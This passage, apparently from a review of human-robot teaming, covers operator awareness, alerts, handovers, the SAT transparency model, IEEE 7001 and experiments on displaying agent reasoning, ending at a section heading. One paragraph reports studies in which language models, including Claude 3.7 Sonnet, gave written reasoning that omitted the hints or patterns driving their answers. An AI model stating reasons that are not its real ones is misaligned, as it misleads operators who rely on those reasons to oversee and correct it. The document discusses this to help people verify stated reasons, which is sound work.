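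When neither the operator nor the robot can foresee a failure, the designer has to weigh the time spent on regular checks against the losses they might prevent. Suppose an operator interrupts the search once a minute to look at the robot for five seconds, and the robot fails unexpectedly once every 200 minutes. The checks take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for each failure. If they only make recovery 40 seconds faster, they aren't worth the time. If they also cut the chance of losing the robot from 15% to 5%, and losing it would set the search back by three hours, they save a further 18 minutes per failure on average, which roughly makes up for the time they take. If the robot might fall on a trapped survivor, the checks are clearly worthwhile.

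A designer can decide how much awareness an operator needs based on how likely and how serious a failure would be, without knowing when it will happen. Senaratne and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that operators always need an overview but need detailed knowledge only when a robot needs help. One of their interviewees made it a rule never to neglect a robot for more than a certain number of minutes. Such a rule takes little effort and does not depend on a prediction, but the operator has to remember to follow it.

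### Preparing an operator to take over

Alerts are the most common remedy. Eleven of the 16 interviewees worked with audio alerts that signaled, for instance, that a robot was idle, had failed at a task or had regained radio contact. Alerts let an operator look away from a robot without missing events the designers anticipated. Interviewees warned that people start to ignore alerts when there are too many, and that a noisy site can drown them out. Some suggested using vibration, or replacing beeps with short spoken messages that name the problem.

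An alert that always directs the operator to the robot that seems to need the most help can make things worse. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a bad wheel. The best decision may be to abandon it, but a system that looks for lack of progress will keep presenting it to the operator. They add that operators may take longer to understand a robot's situation when software chooses the robot for them, because they do not know why it chose that one. If a robot is sliding, the alert should therefore report the slide and show the robot's recent path.

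Adaptive interfaces change what they show, or how the robots behave, according to the state of the operator or the mission. Nine interviewees suggested using eye tracking to alert operators when they have concentrated on one thing for too long, perhaps with a small summary of the wider situation. This would help operators follow the rule about neglected robots. Others suggested giving the robots more responsibility when the operator is overloaded. One pointed out that this would be the wrong response if a malfunctioning robot is causing the overload.

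Operators also differ in what catches their attention, so *Attune* builds a profile of each one. The operator watches recordings of two robots working on separate tasks, each filmed by three cameras, while an eye tracker records where the operator looks. The software selects gaze shifts from the last five minutes of the session, ignoring glances shorter than a tenth of a second. It replays these to the operator, who explains what prompted each one. A language model uses the explanations to label further shifts and draft the profile, which the operator reviews.

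Zhou and colleagues intend the profile for designers who decide how robots should behave. In their example, a hospital robot doing something risky should attract the operator's attention, and the other robots should avoid distracting the operator from it. In their user study, they found both shared gaze patterns and differences between people. The study examined how to elicit explanations and what the gaze shifts were like, so it doesn't show that adjusting robots to a profile would improve anyone's awareness. Operators may also misremember why they looked somewhere, and a profile drawn from a few minutes of ordinary work is unlikely to include how they respond to a rare failure.

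Intermediate autonomy addresses passive processing more directly, by leaving some decisions to the operator. In an experiment reported in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target area and monitored a display by hand while a computer helped locate and identify targets. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer also made that decision. Manzey and colleagues found that participants were worse at returning to manual control after the highest level of automation, and recommended medium levels wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

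Onnasch and colleagues are more cautious, and advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern. They found no level of automation below which it brings benefits without drawbacks. In the damaged building, the operator might choose each room and let the robot drive there. The operator would then know the route, but would have less time for the video and could manage fewer robots. Approving each of the robot's choices would be quicker, but an operator who approves 50 sensible choices in a row may stop considering them.

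In a planned handover, the robot or the procedure gives the operator time to regain awareness before taking control. If the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 10 metres in that time, so it must either detect the difficulty at least 10 metres ahead or stop and wait. A ground robot can usually stop, but a small aircraft in high wind may have no safe way to wait.

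Operators already improvise handovers of this kind. When two robots were in trouble at once, interviewees stopped one or gave it something harmless to do while they dealt with the other. A man working beside an art-making robot ran it at a quarter of its normal speed when he realised he did not know enough about what it was doing. These tactics reduce how much the operator needs to be aware of at that moment, but they slow the mission and work only if the operator recognises the need for them.

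Companies that run delivery robots face the same choice on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of supervising the robots remotely: operators either watch the camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. Operators who watch continuously know each robot's history, but they have to stay vigilant. An operator who responds to alerts can cover more robots but starts each intervention without knowing what led up to it. For a pavement robot that can stop safely, it may be enough to begin the handover with a replay of the last 30 seconds and the robot's reported reason for stopping. This would not help with a robot that fails to detect a problem and keeps driving, so a fleet that relies on alerts also needs someone to check the robots that have not raised one.

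## What a robot should disclose: agent transparency

A robot that reports why it has stopped tells the operator the reason, which a map of its position doesn't show. Watching a robot that picks its own route is a poor way to learn what it intends and why. According to *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, even robot designers find complex reasoning hard to debug from behaviour alone, and non-specialists struggle to build a useful mental model of a robot from watching it.

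Researchers who study agent transparency examine what an interface should show about an agent, meaning a robot or a piece of software that pursues goals with some independence. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By this definition, even a robot with very simple reasoning is opaque if its screen shows only a moving dot.

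### The SAT model

Their scheme, the SAT model, has three levels. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sums up each level as a question:

- Level 1: What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? The interface shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2: Why is the agent doing it? The interface shows the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered and the affordances, which are features of the surroundings that help it, such as a clear line of sight.
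- Level 3: What should the operator expect to happen? The interface shows predicted consequences, the chances of success or failure, and the uncertainty in these predictions.

Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's three levels. They also drew on a framework that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, and on John Lee's proposal that operators should see a system's purpose, process and performance.

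Transparency should sometimes lower an operator's trust in a robot, for example by revealing that its position estimate is unreliable. Chen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: proper use (accepting an agent's correct plan), misuse (accepting a wrong one), disuse (rejecting a correct one) and proper disuse (rejecting a wrong one). An interface that only made operators more willing to accept plans would reduce disuse but increase misuse, so evaluators have to count both.

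### A robot leaves its planned route

A robot is driving itself along the main corridor of a damaged office building towards room 12, where someone may be trapped. Halfway there, it turns into a storeroom. If the screen shows only the robot's position, the operator cannot tell a deliberate detour from a steering fault.

| SAT level | What the screen adds | What the operator can decide |
|---|---|---|
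| 1 | The goal is still room 12. A dashed line shows a new route through the storeroom. | Whether to let the robot go on. The turn was deliberate, but she can stop the robot if a rescue crew is working in the storeroom. |
| 2 | The laser detects an obstacle across the whole corridor. The robot rejected the stairwell because it is too steep. | Whether the reason is sound. On the video, she sees that the obstacle is hanging ceiling insulation, which the robot might push through. |
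| 3 | The robot will arrive in 6 minutes instead of 2. The risk of losing radio contact is about 10%, but could be anywhere from 5% to 25% because nobody has measured the signal in the storeroom. | Whether the detour is better than the corridor. |

To compare the routes, the operator needs her own estimate for the corridor. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the robot will snag on the insulation, which would delay it by 20 minutes. The corridor then takes an average of 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 minutes. If losing radio contact would add 30 minutes, the detour takes an average of 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 minutes, so it looks slightly better. But that holds only if the risk of losing contact is below (10 − 6)/30, or about 13%. The range on the screen extends well above that, so she has reason to test the signal at the storeroom door before she decides.

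Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). That would be enough to approve this detour, but the operator would not learn that the corridor might be passable. Leaving out the reasons is safest when the robot is unlikely to misread its surroundings or a mistake would do little harm.

### How the levels relate to Endsley's

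*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) matches the SAT levels to Endsley's. SAT level 1 supports perception of the agent's actions and plans, level 2 comprehension of its behaviour, and level 3 projection. The match is loose because Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while the SAT levels describe what an interface shows.

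A reason displayed on a screen is one more thing the operator has to perceive. She may read that the corridor is blocked without realising that a crew further along it has lost its way out. The situation also includes the crew, the victim and the state of the ceiling, so she could know every constraint in the robot's plan and still misjudge the search.

The levels also overlap. Level 1 includes intentions, so the dashed line already helps the operator project where the robot will be in a minute. Uncertainty, which the model places at level 3, can arise much earlier. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about the future, and about whether a decision will work. In the corridor, uncertainty about what the data mean matters most, because the laser cannot distinguish insulation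 from a wall. A designer who showed uncertainty only for predictions would omit that uncertainty.

Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the SAT levels independent. They also call the levels interrelated, because a change of plan alters which constraints matter and which outcomes to expect. Both descriptions can be true, because a designer can show only some of the levels but has to update those together. Otherwise, the new route may appear beside the old arrival time.

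### Putting plans, reasons and doubts on a screen

Plans are fairly easy to draw on a map. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, a dashed line marks a possible route and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. Reasons are harder to show. For a system that chooses among several vehicles, Kilgore and Voshell suggested using larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner, and opacity to show how well each vehicle suits the mission. The operator can then see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

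Kilgore and Voshell also proposed a display for a vehicle that has lost communications. A red cross marks where the link failed, and another marks where the vehicle was heading. A new dashed line shows where it is programmed to go while out of contact, and another symbol shows where it will go when the link returns. Chen and colleagues list this display under level 2, although much of it concerns plans and future positions.

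Uncertainty is harder to show well. People tend to misjudge probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it makes failure one-fifth as likely. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, add that marking an outcome as uncertain can help even without a number, especially if the display gives the cause, such as an unknown road condition.

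The wording of a display can also push an operator towards a decision, even when all the figures are correct. People who see a choice in terms of losses tend to take more risks than people who see the same choice in terms of success. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays state the chance of success.

### Transparency in both directions

The operator in the example knows that the obstacle is soft, but the robot does not. The 2014 model covers what the agent discloses to the human, and the 2018 revision adds how the human passes such knowledge back. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent whose plan respects three constraints, x, y and z. An operator with information the agent lacks may realise that z is unimportant and tell the agent to ignore it. If the agent did not disclose its reasons, the operator might not know there was anything to correct.

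The revised model links the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projections in a loop. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate it with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. Choosing the tree determines which obstacles matter and which outcomes to predict. When the vehicle later gets stuck in mud on the way to the sign, it plans again because its progress doesn't match its prediction. A human can intervene by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning, or correcting a prediction. In the office building, the operator could mark the insulation as passable, and the system would recalculate the route and arrival time.

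The agent also needs to understand the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. This goes further than the framework of Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, in which a robot needs to know only its commands and limits. A robot given just the coordinates of room 12 can only try to reach them. If it is also told that someone may be trapped there, it could propose listening through the storeroom wall.

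Operators can also state their priorities more directly. Cha and colleagues describe a path-planning interface by Shaikh and Goodrich in which the operator mixes colours that stand for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". Users found this palette the easiest of four designs to use, but that does not show how well they understood the trade-offs.

Human corrections can be wrong, as when operators forced a robot up a rocky slope until it rolled over. A two-way interface should therefore show the predicted effect of a correction before the robot acts on it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also expect two-way communication to protect operators from too much information, because operators could specify what they need, but they leave testing this proposal to later studies.

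### Lyons's wider scheme

A year before the SAT model, Lyons's *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) included the robot's understanding of the human as part of transparency. It divides transparency into six "models". The first four in the table concern the robot and its surroundings, and the last two concern the human and the team.

| Model | What the robot system should convey | Example |
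|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Its purpose and general rules of conduct | When it might override an order |
| Task | Its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors | It is hovering because it is checking a victim for signs of life |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | It relies partly on ground sensors, which someone may have compromised |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | It has climbed to avoid a threat, and its sensors work less well at that height |
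| Teamwork | Who does what, and the current level of autonomy | It is choosing the route, and the operator is checking the video |
| Human state | The operator's workload, emotions and fatigue | It has detected that the operator is overloaded and proposes to do more itself |

Much of the task, analytical and environment models fits within the SAT levels, but the rules for overriding an order fit less easily, and an operator should learn them before the mission. Lyons suggests using training to teach people a robot's purpose and analytical methods, which would leave more room on the screen for information that changes.

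The human-state model can be wrong. A robot might take an operator's fast heartbeat as a sign of overload when she has just run up a flight of stairs. If it then took on more of the work without telling her, she would be out of the loop and not know why. Lyons wants the robot to communicate its understanding of the operator's state, which would let her correct it.

### Explanations, legible motion and predictability

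Explainability is the ability to answer questions about a decision, often after the event. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* describes transparency as concerned with the present and future, and explainable AI as concerned mainly with the past and aimed at building mental models. Her 2023 article, *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, also divides the information a team needs to share into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork.

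In the office building, transparency means that the operator sees the new route and the reason for it as the robot turns. An explanation might come at the debriefing, where she learns that the robot's software treats anything the laser detects as solid. That is too late to help with this detour, but she will know what to check next time. The National Academies report makes a similar point about fast-moving operations, where people have little time to absorb a long explanation.

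The distinction between transparency and explainability is less clear when there is time to think. According to the same report, an explanation can also come before a decision, such as alongside a recommended course of action. SAT level 2 also consists of reasons, which Endsley's distinction would otherwise assign largely to explainability. The message "corridor blocked" could count as transparency or explainability, depending on when the operator reads it.

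Miller (2021), cited in the National Academies report, disagrees with Endsley about when people can use this information. He argues that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an agent as it works, so they must learn about it beforehand in training and briefings, or afterwards in reviews. Endsley answers that systems that learn keep changing, so what people learned in training goes out of date. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different robots. Briefings suit a robot whose software stays fixed throughout a mission, while a robot that changes its behaviour needs to disclose more as it works. The terms are still unsettled enough that Verhagen's doctoral dissertation at Delft (2026) includes defining them among its research questions.

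Explanations can also do harm. The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations encouraged people to rely too much on automation, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information.

A robot can reveal its goal through movement alone. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible motion, from which an observer can quickly infer an unknown goal, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If a robot is equally likely to be heading for a door on the left or one on the right, the probability that it is going left after it makes a movement *m* is

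P(left | *m*) = P(*m* | left) / (P(*m* | left) + P(*m* | right)).

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be heading for a left or a right door, and observers expect it to start straight ahead with probability 0.5 if it is going left and 0.4 if it is going right. Seeing it start straight ahead raises the probability of the left door only to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. A wide swing to the left might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02. The swing is less predictable but much more legible, because seeing it would raise the probability of the left door to 0.2/0.22, or about 91%.

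Legible motion is most useful to people near the robot, since a remote operator may see only its camera view. It also doesn't show why the robot has a particular goal.

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes observability and predictability of behaviour as one of the most common ways of understanding transparency. However, people can predict what a robot will do without understanding why. An operator who has seen a robot pause at ten doorways will expect it to pause at the eleventh, even if she doesn't know why it pauses. If it pauses because its map is slow to load, her prediction will fail when the map is already in memory.

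### Transparency for swarms

A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate mainly by following local rules. It has too many members for an operator to read each one's reasons. At six seconds per message, reading one message from each of 100 robots would take ten minutes. The messages might not explain the swarm's movement anyway, because that movement emerges from many interactions between robots.

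According to Chen, in 2019 Roundtree and colleagues identified the main challenges of achieving the SAT levels for swarms, and in 2020 they produced design guidelines for swarm displays. One approach is to apply the levels to the swarm as a whole. Level 1 could show the area the swarm occupies, its goal and how many robots are pursuing it. Level 2 could show the rule shaping the swarm's movement, for example that the robots are avoiding the east wing to stay in radio range of one another. Level 3 could show how much of the building the swarm will have searched in ten minutes, with a margin of error.

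A display by Fuchs and colleagues, which Cha and colleagues describe, shows how battery charge limits the area a swarm of unmanned aircraft can cover. Dark shading marks the area the aircraft have covered, and light shading marks what they have yet to cover. Places they cannot cover on their remaining charge stay unshaded. The operator can see the gap in the search without working it out from the battery readings, which the display also provides.

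A display that summarizes a group can hide robots in trouble. In a group of 100 robots, an average charge of 60% could mean that every robot has 60%, or that 80 have 70% and the other 20 have 20%. The interface should therefore show the spread as well as the average, and let the operator inspect the robots that differ most from the rest.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Disclosing a robot's reasons helps only if those reasons drove its actions. Some older systems made this easier to ensure. MYCIN, an early medical expert system discussed in the National Academies report, could explain its advice by tracing the rules it had applied. A conventional route planner can similarly report which obstacle made it reject the corridor.

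A robot that plans with a language model may justify an action with a sentence that does not describe what led to it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. This biased the models towards A, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so in an average of 25% of cases. Both tests used text questions rather than robots, and newer models may do better or worse, but the results show that a plausible reason can leave out what changed the answer.

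A false reason can harm an operator's awareness more than no reason at all. Suppose the robot avoids the corridor because of an old instruction meant for another floor, but the screen shows the insulation as the reason. The operator sends someone to clear the insulation, and the robot still goes through the storeroom. If the screen had shown no reason, she might have looked for the cause herself.

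Developers can check a stated reason by changing the supposed cause in simulation. If the robot goes through the storeroom in 19 of 20 runs with the insulation in place and in 18 of 20 without it, the insulation makes little difference to the route, and the operator would be wrong to expect clearing the corridor to change it. The stated reason may still be real, because the robot may have had two reasons, each sufficient alone. During a mission, the interface can show the laser reading and video beside the stated reason. The operator can then check whether the corridor is blocked, but not whether the blockage made the robot turn.

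### What IEEE 7001 asks for

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, includes honesty in its definition of transparency, so a plausible but false justification would not qualify. The information must also be relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it.

The standard grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and experts who advise in legal proceedings. Each group needs something different. An investigator, for example, needs a record of what the robot did before an accident. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

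1. Documentation explains how the system behaves.
2. Interactive training lets users rehearse working with it.
3. Users can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer.
4. Users can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

Developers can use the grades to specify a new system or assess an existing one. The grades do not correspond to the SAT levels. A robot could earn a level 3 grade for users with a manual, a training package and a button for asking why it turned, and still not show its intended route on the map. An assessor could also confirm that the button works without checking whether an operator can understand the answer during a search.

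## What experiments show about transparency

Researchers usually test transparency by giving people the same simulated agent and varying how much information about it appears on the screen. In many experiments, participants accept or reject the agent's advice, and the researchers count how often they choose correctly. Fewer experiments have measured what participants understood about the agent, and very few have measured what they understood about the rest of the mission.

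### Choosing between an agent's plans

The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT, a project to develop an agent that recommends plans for several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested a simulated version on college students, who had to defend a military base with land, water and air vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Participants also received messages such as patrol reports. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made Plan A the wrong choice.

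Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the screen showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, in text and in a chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added information about uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the results for the two higher levels and the increases from one level to the next. The figures below for the basic plan follow from those increases.

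| Information on the screen | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With five good recommendations in every eight, these rates amount to about 68%, 80% and 86% correct decisions overall.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to agree. If *H* is the share of good plans that people accept and *F* the share of bad plans that they accept, then

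d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. The group averages above give d′ values of roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1, and c values of −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. Participants therefore became much better at telling good plans from bad. Reasons barely changed their tendency to agree, and uncertainty somewhat reduced it.

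Participants took no longer to decide when they had more information, and neither questionnaires nor eye tracking showed a higher workload. They also trusted the agent's suggestions more at the highest transparency level than at the lowest.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar base-defence task but separated uncertainty from other predictions. Their simplest display included the agent's reasons, the next added predicted outcomes, and the fullest added uncertainty. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they responded significantly more slowly as the displays added information. Because every display included the agent's reasons, the experiment tests the value of adding predictions and uncertainty, but not the value of the reasons themselves.

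### Keeping track of a robot in an infantry squad

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Experiments with a simulated version measured awareness directly.

The first experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw only the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications. The second also saw zones that could hinder or help the robot, such as rough ground or an area with good radio contact. The third saw the zones, how certain each zone was, and the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route. Participants watched six scenarios and answered eight questions 18 times each.

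The largest differences were on questions that the first group could not answer from its display. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues excluded these questions from the comparison of all three groups because including them would have been unfair to the first group. On the four questions in the final comparison, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed in a combined test (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question.

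The second and third groups did not differ significantly either (p = 0.978). This is weak evidence against showing predictions, because none of the eight questions were about what would happen next.

A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues filled that gap. Each participant used four displays, in varying order, while watching a virtual environment for threats. The simplest display showed only basic information. Another added the main motive for the robot's action, such as saving time, a third also included predictions, and the most detailed also included uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused for SAGAT-style questions.

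Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display showed predictions and motives than when it showed motives alone. They also projected the robot's future state better with predictions than with either simpler display. Their perception of its current state did not differ between displays, and adding uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit. The differences were modest, with the display explaining about 6% of the variation in comprehension (η² = 0.06) and 7% in projection (η² = 0.07).

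These results don't fully match the SAT model's levels. According to the model, reasons should support comprehension, but here comprehension improved only when the screen also showed predictions. This may be because a motive such as "save time" means little until the screen shows how much time an action would save.

The questions about the future also covered the predicted outcomes of the robot's actions, which the simpler displays did not show. Part of the improvement may therefore come from participants remembering a prediction they saw on the screen. That knowledge is useful, but a harder test would require them to predict something the display did not show, such as what the robot would do if a second route closed.

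Neither experiment tested participants thoroughly on the wider mission. The closest measure was how well they spotted threats around the squad. In their systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report little evidence that transparency affected this in a squad-robot study. So information about the robot did not clearly distract people from their surroundings or help them notice more. In another squad-robot experiment in the review, explaining the factors behind the robot's behaviour in more detail did not improve awareness.

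### Whether reasons persuade people to accept bad advice

An explanation can make a bad plan look well considered. The clearest evidence comes from Australian experiments with an advisory program called the Recommender.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a study in which 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles in each one. They had up to 25 seconds to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, taking into account the importance of each factor and conditions such as rain. An automated aid, the Recommender, suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, its only explanation was how much weight it gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores.

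With the fuller display, participants accepted more good advice, decided faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. But they did not reject more of the bad advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed to do so. For example, when the Recommender failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation. Discrimination (d′) rose only because participants accepted more good advice, and response bias (c) shifted towards agreement.

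An earlier experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, had a worse result. According to the 2024 paper, greater transparency led participants to reject less bad advice and to discriminate less well. van de Merwe and colleagues, however, list what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that transparency improves accuracy. Both accounts could be right if most of the advice was good, as an invented example shows:

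| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted (75 of every 100 are good) | 80% | 92% |
| Bad plans rejected (25 of every 100 are bad) | 60% | 35% |
| Correct decisions overall | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 1.02 |

In every 100 decisions, people with the more transparent display would accept 9 more good plans but also about 6 more bad ones. The display is an improvement only if accepting a bad plan does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a robot near a trapped survivor, accepting a bad plan could do far more harm than that.

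Mercado's participants became better at rejecting bad plans, and so did people working with an agent called RoboLeader. In the first of two RoboLeader experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a simulated convoy while answering messages and looking for threats. The agent sometimes recommended changing the route, and when it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations.

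The source of the agent's mistakes may explain the difference. Mercado's agent was wrong because of outside information, so participants could compare its reasons with the messages they had received. The Recommender made errors in its own calculations, which participants had to find by checking several scores in a few seconds. Reasons are easier to use when they visibly conflict with something the operator already knows.

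The effect of transparency can also depend on whether people expect errors. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew how reliable the advice was before each block of missions. Greater transparency helped them reject bad advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people did not examine the reasons closely enough when they thought the advice was probably right. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues measured how often participants verified advice as well as how accurately they decided. Designers could also measure verification to find out whether operators check an agent's reasons or merely feel reassured by them.

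### Workload and speed

Reading an agent's reasons leaves an operator less time for other tasks, but a message that gives the cause of a problem can save the operator from working it out.

Questionnaires provide little evidence of overload. Of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only two found a rise in workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols, which could mean strain or useful reading. In the other, the increase came mainly from answers to a question about physical demand, and the researchers attributed it to the extra text.

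However, a person can miss things without feeling overloaded. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators found their task less complex when the control room displayed more information about individual automated components. They also noticed more problems in the plant and responded faster. In a third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and the operators had two extra displays showing its activities. They reported no additional workload but noticed fewer problems and checked less of the other information. Keeping up with the agent may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

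Extra information also did harm in RoboLeader. Adding the age of the report, as in "dense fog, one hour ago", removed the benefit of giving the reason. Bhaskara treats this as a sign that too much information can make people complacent. But the addition was a single number, and it was hard to interpret because fog may clear in an hour or last all day. Ambiguity therefore explains the result at least as well as overload, and the message might have worked better with a forecast of when the fog would lift.

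The second RoboLeader experiment gave participants information about both routes. The agent's reasons no longer helped overall, and they appeared to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. When people can compare the routes, an explanation adds less and may only encourage them to follow the agent.

Transparency has had inconsistent effects on response time. It made no difference in Mercado's study, slowed people down in Stowers's study, and sped them up in the 2024 Australian experiment. Helldin and colleagues found that showing the accuracy and uncertainty of sensor data helped people classify targets better, but made them slower and raised their workload. Results vary partly because a display can replace a calculation or add something to read. The Australian participants had to weigh three factors for two vehicles, and the fuller display did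 much of the weighing for them.

Showing operators more information can help even when they must act quickly. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an experiment in which transparency helped people start evasive manoeuvres with unmanned aircraft sooner.

### When uncertainty helps

Showing uncertainty helped most in Mercado's study, where it raised the share of bad plans that participants rejected from 67% to 81%. In the squad-robot experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, it had no measurable effect on awareness. Participants there only monitored the robot and had no recommendation to accept or reject, so they had less use for the information.

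People may also dislike a display that improves their decisions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a report on the IMPACT interface, found that performance rose when the screen showed uncertainty, but usability ratings appeared to fall. A designer who relied on those ratings could remove a feature that prevents mistakes.

The 2024 Australian experiment tested a simpler way of conveying uncertainty. About half of the participants were told whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that this meant 90% or 60%. When its confidence was lower, these participants rejected more advice, both bad and good, and decided more slowly. Overall, they did no better than participants without this information, whichever display they used.

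McGuirl and Sarter got a better result in 2006 with pilots using an aid for dealing with aircraft icing. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a student who rejected all the "somewhat confident" advice.

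A confidence rating is therefore most useful when it changes which option the operator should choose. When advice is still more likely right than wrong, a rating such as "somewhat confident" can prompt operators to check the advice but doesn't show them what to check. A note such as "radio signal unmeasured in the storeroom" gives them something specific to test.

### How consistent the results are

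The following table compares four experiments in which people judged an agent's recommendations.

| Experiment | Decisions about advice | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones | No difference | No difference | Higher |
| Stowers and colleagues | Best with the fullest display | Slower | No difference | Higher |
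| RoboLeader, first experiment | Fewer bad routes accepted with reasons, but not after adding the report's age | No difference | No difference | Lowest with reasons alone |
| Australian experiment, 2024 | Better at accepting good plans only | Faster | Lower | Higher |

Experiments most consistently find that some account of an agent's reasoning helps people decide when to follow it. They agree less about which further details help. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance "consistently" improved with transparency across the IMPACT and squad-robot studies. This overstates the squad-robot results, since transparency had little effect on spotting threats. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including RoboLeader, and concluded that the most transparent display did not always produce the best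 outcome.

Higher trust is not in itself a success. When RoboLeader gave a reason for its advice but not the report's age, users trusted it least and made the fewest mistakes in judging its advice. Their lower trust may have led them to check the advice more carefully.

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for studies published from 2000 to January 2021 and narrowed 1,714 records to 17 experiments. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, with results that varied by task and display. A 2023 review by Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or raising workload, according to the Australian paper.

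In all 17 experiments, the fullest display contained everything in the simpler ones, which makes it difficult to identify the most useful part. If people do best with a plan, its reasons and its predicted outcomes, the outcomes alone might have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that an operator short of time may need only the plan and its outcome, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. A direct test would compare four displays: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, the plan with outcomes, and all three together.

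### Why better decisions do not prove better awareness

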